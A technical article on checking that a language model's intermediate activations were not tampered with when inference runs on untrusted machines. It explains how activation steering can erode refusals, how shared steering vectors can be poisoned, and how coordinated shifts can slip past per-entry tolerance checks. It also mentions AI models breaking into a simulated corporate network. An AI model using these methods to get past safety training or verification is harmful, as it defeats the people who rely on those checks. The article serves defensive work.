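# Verifying the integrity of intermediate activations in untrusted inference pipelines

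## Language model inference and where its activations can be altered

A large language model predicts the next word in a text by computing a long series of intermediate vectors, called activations or hidden states. Verifying their integrity means checking that they are the ones the agreed model would have computed from the given input. This matters because the people who rely on a model often do not control the machines that run it. Companies rent processors in other companies' data centres, and some volunteer networks spread one open model across strangers' home computers. Anyone who can write to the right piece of memory or rewrite the right network message can alter the activations while the model runs, and so alter its behaviour, without changing the prompt or the stored weights (the numbers the model learned in training).

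Activation tampering means changing an activation during inference so that it differs from what the agreed model would compute. A worker is a machine that runs all or part of the model and may be dishonest or compromised. The verifier is the party that wants to know whether the worker did the computation as agreed. The reference computation is the agreed weights, code, number format and input, which together define the correct activations. It includes the number format because two honest machines can round differently.

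### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that researchers often use in experiments, each embedding has 4,096 numbers.

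The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer has two parts. The attention part lets a position in the text draw information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward part works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads a rescaled copy of it, computes something, and adds the result back:

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

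Here $x_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what attention adds and $m_\ell$ is what the feed-forward part adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this running sum as the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because each layer adds to the stream, a vector that an attacker inserts at layer 10 remains a term of the sum at layer 32 unless a later layer cancels it, and every layer in between computes with it.

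After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 scores for Llama 3.1. The softmax function turns the scores $z_j$ into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and the server either draws the next token from them or takes the most likely one. A worker that controls this step can pick any token without altering an activation. Checks on activations cover only the computation up to the scores, so the verifier has to check the choice of token separately.

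### Prefill, generation and the cache

During prefill, the first phase of inference, a language model already has every token of the prompt, so it processes all positions together in large matrix multiplications that keep the processor busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The model has to run once for every new token, and the processor spends much of that time fetching weights from memory. Prefill is therefore much faster per token. Once the answer exists, a verifier can use prefill to process the whole transcript in one pass, without generating any tokens.

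The model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every position in every layer in a key-value cache, which avoids reprocessing the entire history at each step. Attention at later positions uses the key to determine how much weight to give an earlier position, and the value is the information it takes from that position. For Llama 3.1 8B in the usual 16-bit format, the cache grows by about 130 kilobytes per token.

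The cache can make a brief change last. If someone alters the activation of a prompt token after layer 10, layers 11 to 32 compute that token's keys and values from the altered vector, and all later tokens attend to them. An attacker can also write to the cache directly, without altering the activations passed between layers. Serving systems often reuse the cache of a common prompt opening, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, across many requests, so a single bad entry could affect many users. A tampered activation can also have a lasting effect by changing the output token. That token becomes input for the next step, so even if all later computation is correct, it continues from text that the reference model would not have produced.

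### How one model comes to run on many machines

The largest models do not fit on one processor, and operators divide them in several ways. The simplest is a pipeline, in which each machine holds a run of consecutive layers. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, set out the version that volunteer networks use. The client keeps the embedding table and the output matrix, computes the first vectors $h_0$ and sends them to worker 1. Worker $i$ computes

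$$h_i = M_i(h_{i-1}),$$

where $M_i$ stands for its share of the layers, and passes $h_i$ on. The last worker returns its result to the client, who computes the scores and draws the token. During prefill, $h_i$ holds one vector for each token of the prompt; after that, a single vector travels down the pipeline for each new token. With Llama 3.1 8B a prompt of 1,000 tokens comes to about 8 megabytes at each handover, and each later token to about 8 kilobytes. That is little enough to send over a home internet connection, and little enough for anyone on the route to rewrite.

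In a data centre, operators more often split the matrices themselves, so each processor holds a slice of every layer. The processors compute partial results and add them together, typically twice per layer. A dishonest worker has just as much opportunity to alter activations in this arrangement, because any vector it adds to its partial result is added to the total, and the other processors receive only the total. Many recent models also divide the feed-forward part into "experts" and send each token to a few of them. The activation determines which experts the token goes to, so even a small alteration can change the selection. Finally, some services run prefill on one group of machines and generation on another, and send the whole key-value cache between them.

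An activation can be altered in a processor's memory, in the cache, on the links between machines, and in the software that moves it.

### What a changed activation can do

The best evidence on this comes from a technique with legitimate uses. Activation steering adds a chosen vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream at some layer while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

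Researchers choose $v$ to correspond to a trait or topic, which shifts the model's output toward it. Developers like steering because it needs no retraining. An attacker who can write to activations can perform the same operation, so steering experiments also measure what tampering could achieve. Several recent experiments concern refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests.

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and gave them the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. Without steering, the models complied with none. Many of the steering vectors were random, yet even these raised harmful compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. Averaged over 1,000 random directions and all 100 requests, the rate was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B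 and 3.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. Another language model graded the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe, so these figures leave out cases where steering merely broke the model. At the steering strength used for the Llama average, Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell by less than 1%, so a user who asked ordinary questions would probably not notice the change.

Random vectors produce compliance rates of a few per cent, but a purpose-built vector raised compliance on Falcon3 7B from 5.7% to 63.4% and reached 50.4% on Llama 3.1 70B. Results varied across models, and on Qwen2.5 32B the purpose-built vector did worse than random ones.

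In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on the same 100 requests. They used vectors for traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as sycophancy or openness, and also combined steering with two old, simple prompt tricks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the share of harmful answers by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Most of that range appeared only with the prompt tricks. Steering alone typically moved the rate by less than 15 points, although a "self-awareness" vector raised it from 4% to 42% in Qwen2.5 14B. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar side effect for vectors that a developer might add for everyday reasons, such as getting output in a fixed data format.

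The two main studies disagree about why this happens. Li and colleagues find that the damage depends on how far a vector points against the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. The correlation between damage and this alignment was stronger than −0.9 in five of their six models, but absent in the smallest. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no such alignment in their harmful vectors. Their results with random vectors are also evidence against this explanation, because in 4,096 dimensions a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any given direction. Both findings may hold, since the teams drew their vectors from different sources, but together they suggest that monitoring a single direction is not a reliable way to detect tampering.

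Tampering can also make a model less useful. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that changing the activations at only the first token position of the response was enough to move Llama 3 8B towards refusing a harmless request. Shi and colleagues show that one worker can cut a model's answers short with alterations no larger than the differences between honest machines.

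All of these are open models, and most are small by the standards of late 2026. The exact percentages may not carry over to the systems behind large commercial services, but the mechanism should, because those systems also compute their answers from activations held in memory on somebody's hardware.

### Why a hash of the weights misses it

An obvious safeguard is to hash the weight file, that is, to compute a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and to compare it with the fingerprint of the approved model. One line of algebra shows what this leaves open. The last step of a layer has the form $x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}} + Wh + b$, where $x_{\text{in}}$ is the stream before the feed-forward part, $h$ is a vector that this part computes internally, $W$ is a stored matrix and $b$ is a bias, a constant vector that the layer adds whatever the input. Steer the result,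 and

$$x_{\text{out}} + \alpha v = x_{\text{in}} + Wh + (b + \alpha v).$$

Apart from rounding, the steered model computes the same function as an unsteered model with bias $b + \alpha v$. Llama models have no bias at this point, so $b$ is zero and steering in effect adds one. The attacker has in effect edited a weight, but the edit exists only in working memory or in the serving code, so the file on disk is unchanged and its hash still matches.

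Adding a vector to the activations is exactly equivalent to changing a bias only if the attacker adds the same vector at every position. A shift that applies only at selected positions, or that varies with the input, has no equivalent fixed bias, and hashing the model file doesn't detect it either. Runtime tampering also has an advantage over editing the file, because the attacker can apply it to one customer's requests, or for one minute, and then stop. An inspection an hour later would find the approved model running normally.

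### Who could alter activations

Research on machines that return false results in shared computations has focused more on training than on inference, and within training it has concentrated on false gradients, the signals used to update the weights. *SENTINEL* (2026), which studies training in pipelines, argues that false activations are just as serious a threat there and that the literature has neglected them. For inference, it helps to distinguish five attackers by what they can access, because a defence that stops one may not stop another.

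- The network attacker sits on a link between machines. This attacker can read, change, delay, drop or replay messages, but cannot run code on either end and does not hold the machines' secret keys.
- The co-tenant is another customer whose program runs on the same physical machine. Software and hardware barriers keep the two apart, and the co-tenant has to find a flaw in them, for example a way to disturb neighbouring memory cells by reading its own very rapidly.
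- The intruder has taken over the software of one worker. An intruder with full administrative rights can rewrite activations in memory before the worker sends them, and can use the worker's own keys, so that the altered message looks properly signed. Skilled people are no longer the only candidates for this role: in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, though with safeguards off, no active defenders and extra starting access from a setup error.
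- The operator owns or runs the hardware. Besides everything the intruder can do, the operator can open the case, attach probes, swap components and install different firmware, often on many workers at once. A volunteer in a public network is an operator with one machine. Operators also have a motive that outsiders lack, which is to save money by quietly running a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than the customer paid for.
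- The supplier writes something that honest operators install: an inference library, a routine for the graphics processor, a ready-made software image. Suppliers need no access to the running machines, because their code is already there.

The supplier usually gets too little scrutiny. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes how people increasingly share steering vectors, and the example texts used to compute them, over the internet. A malicious contributor can choose example texts so that the resulting vector has its advertised effect, such as producing bullet points, but also weakens the model's refusals. The operator then adds the vector in good faith. If several workers all install the same poisoned vector, their results will agree, and comparing them will not reveal the tampering.

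Hardware faults are a sixth source of wrong activations. A processor can return a wrong product without raising an error. Unlike attacks, faults are unintentional, so a check that catches most random errors may be good enough for faults but useless against an attacker who knows how the check works and chooses an error it misses.

There is no well-documented public case of activation tampering in a deployed service. The closest example is a demonstration by Korznikov and colleagues, who used Goodfire's public interface for steering Llama 3.1 8B. At the default settings, they strengthened a feature with the harmless-sounding label "brand identity", and the model then complied with harmful requests, in one case after saying it would not. However, the interface was designed for steering and the researchers applied it to their own requests, so this did not involve a break-in. The lack of known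 cases is weak evidence that none exist, because inspecting the weights and the prompt afterwards would not reveal the tampering.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity means that the activations are those the reference computation would produce, while confidentiality means that outsiders do not learn them. Confidentiality matters because activations carry information about the prompt, and because a company may want to keep its weights secret. Vendors often sell the two together as secure or private inference, but a system can provide either without the other.

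Encryption can keep activations secret without protecting them from alteration. Some common ciphers combine each bit of the message with one bit of a secret key stream. An attacker who flips a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one, without being able to read either. The usual number formats store a number's sign in one bit, so this attacker can turn 3.7 into −3.7 while the activation stays secret. Conversely, a worker that publishes every activation for anyone to recompute keeps no secrets, but its users can have excellent grounds to trust the result.

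## What counts as a correct activation

The agreed weights, code, number format and input determine an activation only to within rounding error, so two honest workers can run the same model on the same prompt and produce vectors that differ slightly in nearly every entry. A verifier can therefore either specify the reference computation so tightly that only one vector is correct, or accept any vector within some tolerance of its own recomputation.

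*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) identifies five things the tight version has to specify on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs): the GPU model, the exact weights in the format the server uses, the way the operator divides the model among processors, the versions of all the software, and the number of requests the server processes together in each pass. With these fixed, repeated runs of unmodified inference software gave identical bits, except for some models with weights stored as small integers, where one routine added partial sums in whatever order they arrived.

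### Soundness error and false alarms

A check takes the worker's vector $h$ and the verifier's reference vector $h^*$, or summaries of them, and accepts or rejects. Its false alarm rate is the share of honest computations it rejects. Its soundness error is the greatest probability that it accepts a wrong computation:

$$\varepsilon = \max_{h \text{ wrong}} \Pr[\text{the check accepts } h]$$

The probability comes from the verifier's random choices, such as which part of a computation to test. The soundness error is the maximum of this probability over all wrong vectors, because an attacker who knows the check will pick the one most likely to pass. Trying attacks therefore cannot establish that the error is low, since a better attack may exist. A successful attack only gives a lower bound on the error.

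False alarm rates are easier to measure, because honest runs take little effort to produce. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for settling disputes about outsourced computations, raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs. If those trials were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would raise 3,000 false alarms daily, so a verifier that punishes workers automatically needs to be tested on many more honest inputs.

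A verifier's soundness error depends on which deviations count as wrong, so the figure means little without its tolerance. Yao and colleagues count a deviation as wrong if it exceeds their published bounds. By that definition, a verifier that recomputes everything and compares the results has a soundness error of zero, even if an attacker makes changes within the bounds. If any deliberate change counts as wrong, the same verifier has a soundness error of one, because a change within the bounds always passes.

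### Three separate claims

People who say that an inference was "verified" may mean any of three things:

- The right model ran, meaning that the worker loaded the agreed weights and code.
- Every activation was right, meaning that each vector matches the reference computation for this input.
- The returned tokens follow from those activations, meaning that the worker applied the agreed sampling rule to the scores and sent back the result.

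Steering makes the activations wrong even though the worker has loaded the right weights. A worker that secretly runs a cheaper model may still sample correctly from that model's scores. The tokens then follow from the activations, but the activations come from the wrong model. The claim about activations is the most important because, if every activation of a request matches the reference, it hardly matters for that request which weight file the worker loaded.

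Matching activations do not by themselves determine which token is chosen. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice as a fixed function of the model's token scores and a sampler state, which supplies the random numbers. If the parties agree on the starting state, the verifier can recompute each token from the scores. Otherwise, it can only judge whether a token was a plausible draw.

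Qin and colleagues call an inference system deterministic if the same prompt, configuration and starting sampler state always give the same bits and tokens, however the server schedules its work. They point out that a deterministic system can still compute the wrong thing. A server that adds the same steering vector to every request can be deterministic. Someone therefore still has to recompute the activations to check them, although determinism makes that check more precise.

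### Why honest machines disagree

Computers store activations as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation. The order in which numbers are added therefore affects the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. If the machine adds them from left to right, the two large numbers cancel and the total is 1. If it adds −65,504 and 1 first, the exact answer is −65,503, which this format cannot represent, so the machine rounds it to −65,504 and the total is 0.

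A matrix multiplication consists of a great many long sums, which a GPU shares out among its cores. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, show how traffic changes the sharing. Suppose a request needs the sum of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ on a GPU with two cores. If it is the only request, leaving one core idle would be wasteful, so one core adds $a+b$, the other adds $c+d$, and the GPU combines the two. With four requests waiting, both cores have enough to do, and each takes whole requests:

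$$(a+b)+(c+d) \quad\text{becomes}\quad ((a+b)+c)+d$$

The batch size is the number of requests that a server processes together. It changes with the load, so a customer who sends the same prompt twice can get different bits.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the variation between runs to changes in batch size. The usual inference routines are deterministic for a given batch size, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gives the same bits every time. The paper argues against the common explanation that results vary because parallel threads add to the sum in whatever order they finish. Variation from batch size is easier to handle in verification, because a worker can record its batch sizes but could hardly record the timing of every thread.

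Results can also differ between GPUs. They do most matrix multiplication in tensor cores, specialised circuits whose internal rounding and order of addition vary between generations and are largely undocumented. Badash and colleagues found two four-entry vectors whose dot product is exactly 0.002 but comes out as 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares the text that three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters produced on an A100, an L40S and an H100, always taking the highest-scoring token. In the common 16-bit format BF16, the models produced different text on at least two of the GPUs for between 31% and 100% of the problems in a benchmark.

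Such small errors matter because a token flips whenever a change of hardware shifts the gap between the two highest scores by more than the gap itself. Cooper and colleagues found a median shift of 0.063 between GPUs in BF16, while about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1. A long answer has many such positions, and the two texts diverge after the first flip. Making the errors ten times smaller makes flips only ten times rarer, and no level of precision eliminates them. A verifier should therefore feed the worker's tokens into its own copy of the model and compare position by position, rather than compare the worker's answer with one it generates freely, so that one honest flip does not make everything after it look like tampering.

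### What identical bits cost

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so the model always takes its top-scoring token and there should be no randomness. There were 80 distinct versions among the 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

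The team then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, with batch-invariant ones. These add up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical, but the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

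vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, now include such a mode. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta. It runs on GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and the developers have tested it on several dozen models. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a single launch option that works with six attention kernels and sets a default seed for the sampler, so answers are reproducible at temperatures above zero.

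Neither mode always produces identical bits. Qin and colleagues tested each mode with two attention kernels, varying the batch, how the server split the prompt, and the reuse of cached prefixes. They also compared scores computed during generation with scores from a prefill of the same text. This last comparison matters most to a verifier because prefill is the efficient way to check a finished transcript.

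| Configuration | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, Triton | 384 of 384 | 192 of 384 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, Triton | 3 of 384 | 3 of 384 |

*Positions at which generation and prefill gave identical scores in the deterministic modes, as measured by Qin and colleagues.*

Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so its poor results do not contradict the documentation. But they show that a verifier who requires exact equality with a prefill could reject nearly every honest token, depending on the model and a kernel setting. Vosti, an engine by the same authors, matched in all 384 comparisons on both models. It has a machine-checked proof of determinism but is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

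The main objection to the built-in modes is still that they are slow. Zhao and colleagues found that one generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds normally and 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant kernels. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on four GPUs and found that the time per output token rose by a factor of 1.59 to 6.34 in SGLang and 2.83 to 10.3 in vLLM.

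These penalties look avoidable. CoRun keeps the fast kernels and pads every generation batch to one fixed size, which cut the 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. It works best on busy servers, because on a quiet one most of the batch is padding. Detent also keeps fast kernels, but fixes the few settings through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout training and inference with minimal overhead, and *LLM-42* (2026) limits the overhead to requests that need determinism.

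All these methods assume that the worker and verifier have the same type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues dropped that assumption for the matrix multiplications between weights and activations. They avoided tensor cores, fixed the order of every sum, and got identical bits on all three of their GPU types. Attention results still differed on the H100. Such reproducible operators are most useful for settling disputes between workers with different hardware.

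The verifier can also do the extra work itself by imitating the worker's rounding. Badash and colleagues reproduced tensor-core products of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices exactly on an ordinary processor. Cankaya did the same for whole layers of a 4-billion-parameter model. In an attention block with a 4,000-token input, all 71 million intermediate values matched. The worker runs at full speed and only has to log its batch size at each step. If it logs a false batch size, the verifier's rounding will often differ from the worker's, although some neighbouring batch sizes give the same bits.

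### Exact equality, tolerances and directions

Exact equality is the simplest and strictest test. The verifier can compare hashes, and the attacker has no tolerance to exploit. But a hash comparison cannot distinguish an attack from small numerical differences between GPUs. Cooper and colleagues ran standard 32-bit matrix routines on different GPUs. Where the results disagreed, 88% to 99% of the output entries differed, yet the largest difference was about five millionths of the output's scale.

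A tolerance per coordinate accepts the vector if every entry is close enough:

$$|h_i - h^*_i| \le \tau \quad \text{for all } i$$

The difficulty is choosing $\tau$. Yao and colleagues compute a worst-case bound, which assumes that all rounding errors in a sum have the same sign, so the total error grows with the number of terms. They also compute a bound for random errors, which partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of the number of terms. For a sum of 4,096 terms, the second bound is about 16 times tighter. In transformers, measured differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds, so the protocol also uses limits based on measurements. These cap the difference allowed at each percentile of the entries, with a safety factor of three.

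A test on the whole vector can use the relative distance $\lVert h - h^*\rVert / \lVert h^*\rVert$, the length of the difference divided by the length of the reference. Cankaya found distances of 1% to 5% between activations of Qwen2.5 7B computed with two versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for GPUs. To tolerate such a mismatch, a verifier has to set its limit at least that high.

Both kinds of tolerance ignore direction, and a simple example shows how much that gives away. Take a vector with 4,096 entries of size about 1. Its length is $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. Let the tolerance be 0.01 per entry. An attacker can change every entry by exactly 0.01, choosing each sign to push the vector the desired way. The result is a coordinated shift of length

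$$0.01 \times \sqrt{4096} = 0.64.$$

Suppose that honest rounding errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Their total length is also about 0.64, but they have no preferred direction, so they contribute only about 0.01 along the attacker's direction.

| Measure of the difference | Honest errors | Coordinated shift |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single entry | about 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Length | about 0.64 | 0.64 |
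| Component along the attacker's direction | about 0.01 | 0.64 |

The attack's largest entry is smaller than that of honest noise, and the two have the same length. Only the component along the right direction distinguishes them, and it is 64 times larger for the attack. The example understates the weakness of the per-entry test, because a limit of 0.01 would reject this honest noise almost every time. To keep false alarms below 1% per vector, the verifier would have to raise the limit to about 0.047, which would let the attacker's shift reach a length of 3. Percentile limits have the same problem, because they also depend on the sizes of the differences and not on their signs.

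Depth makes it worse. Many protocols check each layer separately: the verifier takes the input that the layer received, recomputes the output and compares. If the worker shifted that input earlier, the shifted version becomes the new baseline. In a model with 80 layers, the attacker can add 0.64 at each one, and in the worst case the shifts add up to

$$80 \times 0.64 \approx 51,$$

against a vector of length 64. Independent honest errors would add up to only about $0.01 \times \sqrt{80} \approx 0.09$ along the same direction. The sum ignores the growth of the vector from layer to layer and whatever later layers do to the shift, which they may shrink or amplify. It is an upper limit for this simple model and not a forecast, though Yao and colleagues did find shifts inside their theoretical bounds that changed a token.

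A tolerance therefore needs an end-to-end test, a directional test, or both. In an end-to-end test, the verifier starts from the original input and computes its own activations through every layer, so the accumulated shift has to fit inside one tolerance instead of 80. That tolerance can be tighter if numerical errors in honest runs grow little with depth, but the evidence on this is mixed. Yao and colleagues, working in 32-bit arithmetic, found that errors stayed flat from the first layers to the last, but Cankaya saw differences between CUDA versions accumulate through the model.

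A directional test requires the verifier to choose which directions to check. A single random direction doesn't work here, because a shift of length 0.64 typically has a component of only 0.01 along it, the same as the noise. Averaging the differences over many tokens works better against an attacker who always adds the same vector. Over 100 tokens, the average of independent errors shrinks to a length of 0.064 while the shift stays at 0.64. But an attacker can vary the shift, and honest errors may not average out if the hardware tends to round one way, so the verifier has to measure those errors first. The verifier can also compare the final scores, each of which is the dot product of the last activation (after rescaling) and one row of the output matrix. This tests the last activation along every direction that can decide the next token.

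## Authenticating activations in transit and committing to them

The receiver of an activation should get exactly the bits that the sender sent, so a check on the link between two workers does not need to tolerate the rounding differences that recomputation can introduce. Standard cryptographic tools for protecting messages can perform this check, and they work equally well on a tensor, an array of numbers such as the activations of one or more tokens.

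### Tags, encryption and signatures

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that depends on the message and on a secret key that both workers hold. The sender computes the tag from the tensor's bytes and sends it along. The receiver computes the tag again with its own copy of the key and rejects the tensor if the two differ. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives hashing the key and the message together as an example of how to make a tag. With some common hash functions, including SHA-256, that simple recipe lets an attacker append data to a message and compute a valid new tag. The standard construction, HMAC, therefore hashes twice:

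$$\text{tag} = H\big((k \oplus p_1)\,\|\,H((k \oplus p_2)\,\|\,m)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $k$ is the key, $m$ is the message, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are public constants, $\oplus$ is bitwise XOR and $\|$ is concatenation. An attacker without the key can only guess the tag for an altered tensor, and a guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$.

Authenticated encryption hides the tensor as well. The most common scheme, AES-GCM, encrypts with a key stream, which alone would not stop an attacker from flipping bits, so it also computes a tag over the encrypted bytes. The receiver discards the tensor if the tag doesn't match. The sender has to supply a nonce, a number it never reuses with the same key. If a worker restarts and counts its nonces from zero under its old key, an attacker can compare messages that share a nonce to learn how the tensors differ, and can then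 forge tags.

The sender and receiver share a MAC key, so either could have produced a given tag, and the receiver can't use it to prove to a third party what the sender sent. A digital signature can prove this, because the sender signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for inference on strangers' machines, has workers commit to and sign the hidden state at every token and every handover. A scheduler relays the states, logs them and signs them again.

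### What the tag has to cover

If a tag covers only a tensor's values, an attacker can easily record a genuine tensor with its tag and deliver both somewhere else. The sender therefore has to include the tensor's context in the tagged data.

| Field | What an attacker can do if the tag omits it |
|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | Pass off one worker's tensor as another's |
| Request | Put one customer's activations into another's answer |
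| Layer | Deliver the output of layer 20 where that of layer 40 belongs |
| Token position | Reorder the prompt |
| Model version | Mix activations from old and new weights after an update |
| Shape and number format | Make the receiver misread correct bytes |
| Counter | Replay an earlier tensor for the same place |

The tag should also cover the number format, which is easy to forget. The two bytes that encode 1.0 in BF16 encode 1.875 in FP16, the other common 16-bit format. The fields also need fixed lengths or separators. Without them, request 1, layer 12 and request 11, layer 2 both begin with "112" and can share a tag.

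The counter prevents replay when every other field repeats. Suppose a user discards a partly generated answer and asks for a new one under the same request number. Position 500 now holds a different token, but the old tensor for position 500 still carries a valid tag. If the sender numbers its messages and the receiver rejects any number that isn't higher than the last one it accepted, the receiver will reject the old tensor. A gap in the numbers also shows that a message is missing, though authentication can't guarantee delivery.

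AES-GCM accepts such context as associated data, which is sent unencrypted but covered by the authentication tag. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this for hidden states sent between a user's device and a cloud server. The associated data includes the session, the block number and instructions on how much of the stored cache the server may use. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) covers whole conversations. The client picks a fresh random number of at least 128 bits for each request, so the provider cannot reuse an old response and its proof. Each turn gets a hash of the software release, model, session, turn number, input, output and the previous turn's hash, so changing or reordering an earlier turn invalidates every later hash.

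Some services give the client an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the client sends back with the next message. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes how one person's encrypted block also works in another person's account if nothing links it to a user, and recommends putting the user's identifier in the associated data. Tying blocks to one session is harder, because users legitimately branch and shorten conversations.

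Shared key-value caches raise the same difficulty, because a server that reuses the cache of a common prompt prefix cannot tie that cache to a single request. The server can instead tag the cache together with the model version and a hash of the exact tokens that produced it.

If a group of workers shares one key, a compromised worker can forge messages from any other member, even if the tag covers the sender's name. A separate key for each pair of workers avoids this. Ultra Ethernet, a new networking standard for AI clusters, allows group keys, and according to heise's *Ultra Ethernet is ready*, each member of a group trusts all the others.

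### What serving software does by default

Common inference software does almost none of this by itself. According to vLLM's *Security* page, all communication between a deployment's machines is insecure by default, including activations sent in pipeline- and tensor-parallel setups and key-value cache transfers. Part of this traffic uses PyTorch's distributed features, which send messages unencrypted, have no authorization protocol and accept connections from anywhere. The page recommends putting the machines on an isolated network behind a firewall.

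llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on modest hardware, can also spread a model over several machines. Its documentation calls this feature "fragile and insecure" and warns against using it on an open network. Arm's *Configure the worker nodes*, a tutorial for the feature, explains that each worker listens on a socket for parameters, tokens and hidden states. The launch command in the tutorial accepts connections on every network interface and relies on the cloud provider's firewall rules to keep strangers out.

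Isolation is a reasonable defence, but only if it is configured correctly. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in a database of software flaws, describes a flaw in vLLM's cache transfer. PyTorch listened on all network interfaces even when operators specified a private address. Anyone who reached the service could send it malicious data and take control of the server. NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* records a related flaw in an older vLLM engine. The engine unpacked messages from other machines with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads, so an attacker on the network could use those messages to break into the receiving machine.

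The security company Oligo found similar unsafe message handling in several inference frameworks. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* also counts thousands of sockets on the public internet that use ZeroMQ, the messaging library involved, though the count isn't limited to inference software. After Oligo reported the problem, Nvidia added HMAC checks to TensorRT-LLM in May 2025.

Large clusters often use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server write directly into another's memory without involving the processor. RDMA has no built-in encryption or authentication. Packets in its common Ethernet version carry a checksum, but it has no key, so an attacker who changes a packet can compute a new one. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) cites earlier work that hijacked RDMA connections despite the protocol's access keys and sequence numbers. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024)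 describes a remedy, sRDMA, that adds a MAC to each packet header. heise reports that Ultra Ethernet goes further, encrypting connections with AES-GCM as standard and protecting against replay. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* traces the design to IPsec, an established protocol for encrypting network traffic, and to Google's internal data-centre encryption.

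### What protecting the traffic costs

The cipher is fast. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 13.9 gigabytes per second for AES-GCM on one processor core, and about 10 on the encrypted path between processor and GPU. Transfers of up to 64 kilobytes took a fixed 3 to 6 microseconds. At those rates, the 8 megabytes that a 1,000-token prompt sends from one Llama 3.1 8B worker to the next take just under a millisecond to encrypt, and each later token takes a few microseconds. Sending the prompt's activations over a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes more than half a second, so volunteer networks have little reason to skip encryption.

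In a data centre the network is much faster, and encryption can become the bottleneck. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) cites measurements of 3 gigabytes per second between protected cloud machines and 40 between unprotected ones. The protected machines were slower because they had to route GPU data through the main processor. The paper also cites an overhead of up to 90% for IPsec. These figures predate the newest hardware, which also encrypts the links between GPUs within a server.

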